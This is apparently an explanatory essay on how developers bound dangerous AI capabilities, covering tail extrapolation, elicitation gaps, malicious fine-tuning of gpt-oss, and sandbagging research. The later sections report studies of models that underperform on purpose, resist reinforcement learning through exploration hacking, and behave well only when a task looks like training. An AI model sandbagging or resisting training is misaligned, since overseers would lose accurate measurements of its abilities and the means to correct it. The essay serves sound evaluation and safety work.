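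They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel tail. The logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ is then close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back to a probability.

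For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of producing dangerous instructions, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹, even though a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no dangerous reply.

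Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact. This takes little compute but misses other useful answers.

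The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Yet 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method did better with larger tests. When it used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within one order.

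The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. An upper limit at 95% confidence should be too low at most 5% of the time, so a developer would have to add a safety margin to use a forecast as a limit. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as a future improvement. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they did not check any forecast across more than three orders of magnitude.

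Later results are mixed. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with their estimates of how often a judge would call a reply harmful, and they report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on toxic prompts from real users, measuring the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models.

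They trace the error to two assumptions. The first is that the tail stays straight up to deployment scale. If it bends, the forecast can be too high or too low. The second is that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will do worst in deployment. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attack prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one, so the line described only the ordinary prompts. No method of drawing the line can fix this if scores on ordinary prompts are a poor guide to scores on rare ones.

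Schwarzer and Niekum propose instead to train the model until its worst results follow the line. In the same experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. They have trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model might lower its risk scores without becoming safer.

### Many environments at once

A developer usually needs limits for several settings. The payroll task, for example, might come in a hundred versions, with different operating systems, defences and industries. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) calculates how many samples are needed to estimate a model's average performance in each of m environments to within an error ε.

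If the environments have nothing in common, the number grows in proportion to m/ε². For 100 environments (m) and an error of five percentage points (ε), m/ε² is 40,000, which must still be multiplied by a constant that the theory doesn't specify. Estimating only the worst environment doesn't reduce the number, because the tester doesn't know in advance which one it is.

When the environments overlap, the tester can draw one set of tasks from a shared distribution and reweight the results for each environment by how common each task is there. The number of samples then grows with (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the accepted probability of error and V measures how far the environments lie from the best shared distribution. V is zero if the environments are identical and m − 1 if they share no tasks. With V = 1 and δ = 5%, the hundred environments need about 6,000 samples instead of 40,000,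 again ignoring constants.

A developer who sees no successes and only wants to rule out a success rate above 5% has an easier problem. For one environment, 59 failures are enough to do this with 95% confidence. But if the developer calculates a separate 95% limit for each of a hundred environments, up to five of those limits could be expected to be wrong. For 95% confidence in all of them together, a standard correction requires 149 failures in each environment, or 14,900 in total.

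Wu and colleagues also prove that some claims would take too many queries to test in practice. Suppose a program takes inputs of 40 binary digits, so there are about a trillion possible inputs. A tester wants to know, to within 1,000, how many of them trigger some behaviour, and can choose inputs freely but cannot look inside the program. Their theorem implies that about 137 million queries are not enough, because the program might show the behaviour on no inputs or on a block of 2,001 that the tester will probably miss. They prove this for simple logic circuits and expect something similar for neural networks.

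The theorem is consistent with the 3/n rule. After 137 million random inputs without a success, the rule gives an upper limit of about two in 100 million on the success rate for random inputs, and the true rate is lower. But an attacker who knows one of the 2,001 inputs succeeds every time.

### What the calculation holds fixed

Each of these limits applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks, but attackers do not choose their targets or prompts at random. Test tasks can also be easier than real ones. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a success rate measured there may overstate what the model would achieve against a well-defended company.

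The limit also applies to only one elicitation setup. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when its attempts reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have taken it further.

The limit also holds only if the model's effort stays the same. After 3,000 deliberate failures, the formula gives a limit of 0.1%, and another 27,000 would lower it to 0.01%, even if the model could succeed whenever it tried.

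## Searching for a model's best performance with prompts, tools and larger budgets

A count of failures gives an upper limit only for the setup tested, so a developer who wants a useful limit must first look for the setup in which the model performs best. Much of this search requires no further training.

### The steps of the search

If the developer with the payroll server suspects that its fifty runs failed because of the setup, it should first remove refusals. Models trained for the public often decline to attack a network, which lowers the score but isn't evidence that the model can't do it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, at the highest settings and with the best scaffolds available. These tests aim to approximate what the attackers OpenAI has in mind could get out of the model.

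Adding one sentence to a prompt can raise a model's score a great deal. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran several models on CyberSecEval 2, the benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first did badly. The benchmark's prompt for buffer overflows did not mention that the program had a flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, the average score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with twenty attempts per task. A score of 1.0 means the model fully solved every task.

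The developer then adds tools and a scaffold. For the payroll task, the model needs at least a command line that returns the output of each command and room to reason before it acts. It also needs a way to keep notes, because a long intrusion can produce more text than the model can process at once. After that, the developer can allow more attempts, more steps in each attempt and more reasoning at each step.

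A score does not show why a run failed, so the developer has to read the transcripts and decide which failures to repair. Guidelines from 2024 for testing autonomous agents class a failure as spurious if it has an easy repair that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and a model that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Under the guidelines, the evaluator repairs such failures even during the final test, or counts the run as a success.

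A real failure has no obvious repair, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The evaluator tries to fix these failures on practice tasks but does not fix any that appear in the final test. Some failures are harder to classify. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget before it finishes, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause mistakes on others. Under the guidelines, the evaluator may repair these failures during the final test or work on them only in practice.

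Practice ends when the evaluator has fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the major causes of the remaining failures. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, it can also end once the evaluator has dealt with the five most important causes.

A developer that wants a low score could call every failure real. To prevent this, the evaluators have to record why each failed run failed, so that an outsider can check the reasons against the transcripts. If the evaluators' choices about which runs to exclude or repeat lower the total score significantly, the outsider should suspect manipulation. The guidelines describe their recommendations as informed guesses, based on experience with testing models. When they were written, they had not yet been tried in a full evaluation, and the types of failure had not been confirmed to be distinct.

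### Separate tasks for practice and for the final test

The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and its structured protocol is a checklist meant to make it more of a science. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They find and fix egregious failures, and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report what did not work, so that colleagues do not repeat it. The Institute found that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The best scaffold for last year's model may therefore work badly with this year's, and a developer that reuses it may wrongly conclude that ability has fallen.

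The protocol also guards against data leakage, in which information from the test tasks influences the setup. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, describes how to do this in more detail. Evaluators begin with two to five exploratory tasks to see how the model behaves. They then try out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks. They keep the remaining 20–30% for the final test and don't look at them until they have fixed the setup. These percentages are a rule of thumb, because the number of tasks in each set is what matters. The guidance covers automatically graded tests, mostly of questions and answers, but many of its practices also apply to agents.

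The final tasks have to be new because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same twenty tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%. If the results are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one prompt will score 50% or more. An inflated score is a safer error than a low one when estimating an upper bound. But the evaluator may also choose a setup that suits the practice tasks and does badly on new ones, and then the final score will be too low.

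Using some tasks to search for a good setup leaves fewer for the final test, which weakens the statistical limit. If a developer has 100 intrusion tasks, keeps 25 for the final test and sees no successes on them, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 11.3%. With no successes on a final test of all 100 tasks, the limit would be 3.0%, but the developer would have had no tasks for finding a good setup.

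Reading the transcripts can also expose false successes. Some of CyberSecEval 2's harder tasks, in which the model has to crash a program, contained a check that made the program crash on almost any unusual character. When Glazunov and Brand removed the check and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a score can also be too low because the company hosting the model may run a compressed version or allow shorter inputs. Evaluators can catch this by comparing their early results with scores that the developer or others have published.

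### How large the gap can be

Naptime, Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score more than any number of extra attempts with the old prompt would have. The original test gave the model a whole program's source code, asked for a single line of input that would exploit it, and allowed no reasoning in the reply. Naptime let the model reason at length, look through the code, run Python scripts for exact calculations, and watch the program in a debugger. It also checked each solution automatically. The table shows the average scores on the buffer-overflow tasks.

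| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% in the benchmark's original paper and 2% when Google repeated the test. Both are average scores that include partial credit, so neither is the share of flaws that the model fully exploited. In Google's repeated runs with the old prompt, every success was partial. Meta's researchers, who created the benchmark, had concluded from the low scores that language models in their state at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. They drew this upper bound from a test that kept the models from working as a human expert would.

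GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same scaffold. To use Naptime, a model has to call several tools in the right order without a mistake, and smaller models often could not. A developer therefore cannot assume that the elicitation gap measured on an old model will be the same for a new one, since a more capable model may be able to use tools that did not help the old one. The perfect score overstates what GPT-4 Turbo could do in practice, because every test program was known to contain a flaw. Glazunov and Brand point out that much of real security research is finding the right place to look.

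The setup still makes a large difference in 2026. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of environments that humans can all solve. On 3 September, it scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and at 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models, because the standard harness is the same for every company. For an upper bound, only the higher figure matters, since a user can choose the better harness.

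Spending more can have a similar effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two within a fixed budget and reportedly solved five across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000. A bound based on the first result could therefore apply only to users with a similar budget.

### A few long tasks with human help

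An average score needs many runs, so evaluators keep each one cheap and unsupervised. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a poor way to find the best a model can do. They recommend adding a few long, messy tasks, usually in real settings, with a larger budget for each. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a crashed server or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated users. The researchers then study the logs closely instead of calculating one overall score.

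In their own trial, the researchers asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Two rehearsals before the real attempt exposed faults in the setup. The researchers told the agent that it was being tested and that it could hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs. They thought it might otherwise avoid asking for help and perform below its ability.

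The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in the agent's software. The fifth was due to the agent's own failure to find login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had finished its review. A cheap automated test could have stopped the agent at any of these obstacles and recorded a failure.

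With this method, another group could not repeat the run exactly, and because information on the internet changes, the same test a year later would not be comparable. Differences between two runs of one agent may be larger than the differences between agents, so the agents can't be ranked. Human help also makes it harder to tell what the agent did alone. Kapoor and colleagues say that classifying the software crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. They published the full logs, which let others check their analysis but not repeat the experiment.

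For a safety decision, the best case is a lower bound on what agents can do, although Kapoor and colleagues call it an "upper bound". After a single failed run, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate would have been 95%, so an open-world evaluation can refute a claim that a model cannot do something but can hardly support one.

### Whether a plateau is a ceiling

Developers usually stop searching when further changes no longer raise the score. Glazunov and Brand's results show how this rule can fail. On the corrected version of the program-crashing tasks, GPT-4 Turbo with the original prompt scored 0.26 with one attempt and 0.32 with either ten or twenty. An evaluator who changed only the number of attempts would have taken 0.32 for the model's limit, when it was only the limit with that prompt. With Naptime, the same model scored 0.51 with ten attempts and 0.55 with twenty.

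Naptime's results also depended on how many attempts and steps the model was allowed. On the original version of those tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with twenty attempts of up to 16 steps each. Forty attempts raised this to 0.68, and twenty attempts of up to 32 steps raised it to 0.76. Doubling the step limit helped more than doubling the number of attempts, and an evaluator would have had to try both to know this. Scores may also stop rising because the test has no harder tasks, as when GPT-4 Turbo reached 1.00 on the buffer overflows.

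A plateau is more convincing if it persists through several kinds of change and the evaluator can explain it. With the original prompt for buffer overflows, Glazunov and Brand expected scores to level off at about 0.50, because the models found only partial solutions, each worth half a point. With an explanation like this, the evaluator knows what to change next. If the transcripts instead show the model making the same conceptual mistake under every prompt, scaffold and budget, a real limit is more likely.

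A second team can also check the bound. Under the 2024 guidelines, evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, other people then try to improve it, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the evaluators' prediction. A large improvement by the second team refutes the bound, and a small one makes it more credible. But both teams may know the same techniques, and neither can test scaffolds that haven't been invented yet.

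The budget also has to be large enough for performance to plateau. AISI's budget was too small for this when it ran Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated network. Kapoor and colleagues report that on many real tasks, agents keep improving as the budget grows. They recommend publishing the cost with the result, so that readers can judge whether more money would have changed it. For the payroll server, a developer could plot the success rate at $50, $500 and $5,000 a run. If the curve is still rising at $5,000, the developer can't use it to bound the success rate of attackers who can spend more.

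OpenAI accepts much of this. Its framework treats a one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and other techniques keep improving. The company says it allows for this uncertainty and reassesses its tests as methods change. But the framework also lets an internal advisory group conclude that a model has not reached the High or Critical threshold if its scores on automated tests stay below preset levels. That conclusion requires an upper bound. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of such evaluations is to give an upper bound.

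The company could reconcile the two by setting the preset levels well below the real danger threshold, to leave room for better elicitation. The framework's chapter on measuring capabilities doesn't specify the size of this margin, and past gaps are a poor guide. A margin large enough to cover GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 0.02 to 0.71 would put almost every model over the threshold, but a margin of ten percentage points would have been far too small for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the rules for such decisions may change.

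## Fine-tuning a model to bring out its full ability

Unlike better prompts, better scaffolds or larger budgets, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can bring out abilities that no prompt has reached and teach new ones. The developer of an open-weight model has to account for both possibilities, since attackers can retrain the model. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, fine-tuning is also one of the few remedies researchers have tested against deliberate underperformance.

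### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the stronger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For earlier open-weight releases, developers had reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, but that figure is of little use when an attacker can train the refusals away.

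OpenAI's researchers began by describing the attacker they had in mind. It understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data on the dangerous subject, and can spend seven figures in US dollars on computing. It cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, because an attacker that could would not need gpt-oss. The researchers then played this attacker, using the reinforcement-learning system that the company uses to train its own reasoning models.

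The researchers first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. They added material on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because the model was furthest behind human experts at this task. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text. They reserved the professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test.

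The main comparison was with o3, a leading closed-weight OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold of its Preparedness Framework in both subjects. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the biology results with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

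| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
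| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Professional capture-the-flag | Breaking into test systems | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Attacks with many steps | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

Fine-tuning raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it improved at biology. On the long written answers, the fine-tuned model passed the expert baseline of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, it stayed below 54%, the score at the 80th percentile of human experts, despite training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average across these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

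In cybersecurity, the training raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these general skills before the study.

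The researchers then tried fine-tuning on worked examples and two ways of using repeated attempts. None of these added more than four percentage points. They extrapolated from their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker who privately searches public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system so many failures would probably expose the attacker.

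### Why the comparison with o3 carries the argument

OpenAI describes the High threshold in words, and no benchmark score corresponds to it, so the company could not tell from scores alone whether fine-tuned gpt-oss was below the threshold. It could only show that fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, which it had already judged to be below High. This comparison shows that gpt-oss is below High only if o3 really is below High, the tests rank models by the ability that matters, and no attacker with the assumed resources can be much better than OpenAI at training gpt-oss.

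In biology, the researchers gave gpt-oss special training that they did not give to o3, though they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. This favoured gpt-oss, so o3's lead on most tests probably reflects greater ability.

But o3's rating was itself a rule-out claim, and any error in it carries over to the conclusion about gpt-oss. The margin in biology may also have been small. OpenAI had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, and gpt-oss matched o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and on SecureBio's tests. In cybersecurity, both models scored zero on the simulated networks without hints, so the result doesn't show which was closer to succeeding.

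The bound also depends on how well OpenAI could train a model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their datasets were fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training data. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology once neither model refused, which suggests that restoring the documents would gain little. Still, nobody can withdraw gpt-oss, so attackers can apply any better method published since.

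OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the study underestimates what they could do. This does not weaken the claim that gpt-oss adds little to the existing risk, because if training improved the rivals, gpt-oss would add even less. But the result is only weak evidence that the total risk is low. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one, the small increases can together pass the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as added risk.

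They sought comments from outsiders, including METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and hoped that other developers would use the method. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) now calls tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider other changes an attacker could make, such as merging the model with another or training it on another model's outputs. These recommendations don't show whether developers follow them.

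In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should describe the assumed attacker before they test, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. A developer that chooses the attacker after testing could pick one the model happens not to help. Zhang's profile covers technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI was unusually specific about its attacker's skill and money, but it set no limit on time, and a patient attacker can wait for better training methods.

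The argument from comparison will also become harder to use, because it requires a model that is at least as strong as the new one and still below the threshold. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In February 2026, OpenAI began to treat some of its own models as High in cybersecurity. If an open model caught up with those models, its developer could not use their ratings to show that it was below the threshold.

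### Password-locked models

Fine-tuning gives a useful bound only if it brings out what the model can do, and sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability, could prevent this. A model might work out that a high score would lead to restrictions and underperform on purpose. A developer might train a model to fail at certain tasks so that it passes a safety test. Sandbagging can also be accidental, for example when training meant to remove a dangerous ability only hides it.

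Researchers don't know the true ability of an ordinary model, so they study models that they have made to underperform. A password-locked model does badly on a task unless its input contains a password. Researchers can use the password to measure the hidden ability, then check how much of it another method recovers without the password.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced password-locking and found that fine-tuning on a few correct examples was effective at bringing out the locked abilities. Reinforcement learning also largely succeeded. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with several kinds of training and found that fine-tuning generally worked best. However, an outside evaluator does not know in advance whether a model is locked.

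### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, put a team of testers in that position. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Cedar sandbagged on a wide range of tasks and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges, while Baobab, Maple and Yew did not sandbag. Some models in both groups also behaved oddly in ways that did not affect their scores, such as switching languages while reasoning.

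In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Cedar behaved so much like a weaker model that the team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts, which fits Mahran's theorem that no behavioural test can expose an exact copy.

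Prompting misled the team most. It had expected a good prompt to help a sandbagging model more than an honest one, but many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, helped honest models just as much. The team also misjudged Yew, an enlarged copy of a small model it had received as a trusted reference. The added layers did nothing, but the team expected such a large model to score higher and put the probability that it was sandbagging at 95%. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, pointed to Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them.

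In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task it tried, it trained repeatedly on one correct worked example from a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the increases matched the amount of sandbagging well across tasks, so the team changed its verdict on Cedar. It also withdrew its suspicion of Maple. But it now cleared Oak, because it had run out of time to train on the capture-the-flag challenges. It finished with two correct verdicts out of five, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

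After the game, the researchers ran the missing experiment and found that a single worked example raised Oak's score on the capture-the-flag challenges by 35 percentage points. One worked example of a task had therefore restored full performance in both sandbagging models.

### Removing underperformance without proving it

The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

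A higher score after training can therefore mean that the model was holding back (sandbagging) or that it learned something from the example. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging. Suppose also that 95% of sandbagging models and 30% of honest ones would gain ten points from the training. If the model gains ten points, the chance that it was sandbagging rises to only about 26%.

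An evaluator who wants an upper bound can train every model on correct examples and use the higher of its scores before and after training, without knowing why the score rose. An honest model may improve too, but this isn't a problem because the evaluator doesn't treat improvement as evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers concentrate for now on removing possible sandbagging. They still want better detection, partly because developers need to know whether the removal has worked.

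A bound obtained by fine-tuning may be too high. Oak gained 35 points from the worked example but only 13 from its password, which suggests that much of the larger gain was probably new learning. The higher bound is still appropriate for an open-weight model, since attackers can train the model too. But a user who can only send messages to a model on the developer's servers might never get the performance that training produced.

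Two kinds of training that require no examples of the task did worse. Training the models to stop refusing brought out none of the hidden ability, so a developer cannot assume that a helpful-only model is showing its full ability. Training on one task and testing on another raised Cedar's scores but had almost no effect on Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task. A developer that suspects its model of sandbagging on the payroll server would therefore need examples of successful intrusions into similar networks. It would also need a different network for the final test, or the model might repeat the steps in the examples.

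The evidence is thin because the final game included only one blue team and two sandbagging models, both built from the same version of Meta's Llama. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms to serve its own goals.

### Models that resist reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples, only a way to score the model's attempts. But it can strengthen only what the model tries. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above the average, and the model learns nothing from the scores. With sixteen attempts in each group, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would produce a success in only about one group in 625. In exploration hacking, a model would prevent training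 from strengthening an ability by deliberately avoiding the approaches that succeed.

Jang, Falck and colleagues showed that this can happen in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, to underperform in certain contexts, then tried to restore its ability with reinforcement learning. One experiment imitated OpenAI's biology training of gpt-oss, with a mock search tool in place of the web. The training improved the original model, so the method worked. The altered model also improved on ordinary questions, but its accuracy fell on questions tagged as an evaluation, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

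A coding experiment had a similar result. The original model passed about 65% of test cases, and the altered one passed about 20% when there were signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning doubled or tripled the score of a weakly altered version but barely improved that of a more strongly altered one.

Training on correct examples worked where reinforcement learning had failed. On the tagged biology questions, ten steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. In coding, about 100 steps restored the strongly altered model. The coding examples came from a smaller model and were filtered to keep only the good ones. So the examples need not come from a human expert or a stronger model, as long as a weaker model sometimes succeeds and someone can check its work.

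OpenAI's bound for gpt-oss rests mainly on reinforcement learning, so it assumes that the model did not resist training. That assumption looks reasonable. The biology scores rose during training. The cybersecurity scores did not, but fine-tuning on successful examples did not raise them either. The examples would probably have helped if gpt-oss had been avoiding solutions it could find.

Jang and colleagues also had to train their models to resist. They found that leading models can reason about holding back during training when they know enough about their situation. They think these models don't resist on their own mainly because they aren't inclined to act on such reasoning, rather than because they lack skill at it. A separate language model that read only the final answers could tell the models trained to resist from honest but weaker ones. But the models trained to resist reasoned openly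 about underperforming, and a model that did not might be harder to detect.

### Switching off the suppression

Testers with access to a model's parameters can also try to disable whatever holds the ability back. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared the activity of a model's attention heads when it was told to answer correctly and when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Heads that normally worked closely together did so less when the model was sandbagging.

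The researchers then switched off the small share of heads whose connections had weakened most. This recovered part of the suppressed performance in all four models they tested, more than switching off random heads did. It lowered accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 percentage points.

Retraining the selected heads worked better. On a general-knowledge test, Mistral-24B scored about 24% when it had an incentive to fail. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples raised its score to 68% on average, and retraining only the selected heads raised it to 71%. The difference is small, but the results of ordinary fine-tuning varied much more from run to run.

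Results on password-locked models conflict with those of the auditing game, where fine-tuning on one example was enough and prompting was unreliable. Full fine-tuning brought two locked Mistral models to averages of only 28% and 18%, while retraining the selected heads brought both to about 52%. Putting five correct examples in the prompt, without any training, did about as well as retraining the heads, at 58% and 51%. The results may differ because Niyigaba and colleagues took their examples from a general-knowledge benchmark. If those examples differed from the locked task, the experiment was closer to the training across tasks that had failed with Oak. An evaluator who wants an upper bound would do well to try all these methods and keep the highest score.

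### Abilities that nobody can demonstrate

Training on correct examples gave the best results in the auditing game and against models that resisted reinforcement learning, but such examples do not exist for every task. A network security tester could write some for the payroll server, but Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that nobody can write them for an ability that no human has. Taylor and colleagues add that it may be infeasible to produce ideal answers for open-ended work such as research. Training on examples written by another model can also disrupt a reasoning model's way of working, so it scores below its ability.

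Reinforcement learning can replace examples only on tasks where people can check the results. For tasks they can't check, the developer can only train the model on other tasks and hope that it stops underperforming on these too. Oak's results show that this doesn't always work.

Training might also leave a model's strategy of underperforming intact. Taylor and colleagues describe a model that does well whenever a task looks like training, for instance because the answers are easy to check, and underperforms elsewhere. The training then has no failures to correct. Researchers have not yet established whether a model could keep this up through thorough training.

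The shortage of examples already affected the gpt-oss study. OpenAI's training set had many cryptography puzzles but no real zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. The company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on a model's skill at finding zero-days, but a developer can't assemble a large set of worked examples until people or other models have found many such flaws.

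## Ruling out a capability with hard tasks, human trials and staff judgement

Better prompts, larger budgets and fine-tuning give a developer the highest score it can get from a model, but the developer still has to connect that score to a danger. It can't test the danger directly, for example by having the model release a virus. Developers therefore base most rule-out claims on a smaller task. They argue that the model cannot complete a dangerous project because it fails tests of a skill the project requires.

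A system card is the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats rare expert talent as the limiting factor for novel biological and chemical weapons, and finds that the model falls short of replacing it.

### The two premises

The argument assumes that the skill is necessary for the project and that the test measures the skill. In the payroll example, the developer might argue that an intruder has to write a working exploit for the server's software, and that the model has failed forty exploit-writing tasks. But an intruder who can get in with a stolen password doesn't need an exploit. The test also doesn't measure the skill if the scaffold cut off the model's programs halfway, or if the model deliberately underperformed. A developer that is 90% sure of each premise may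 be only 80% sure that both are true.

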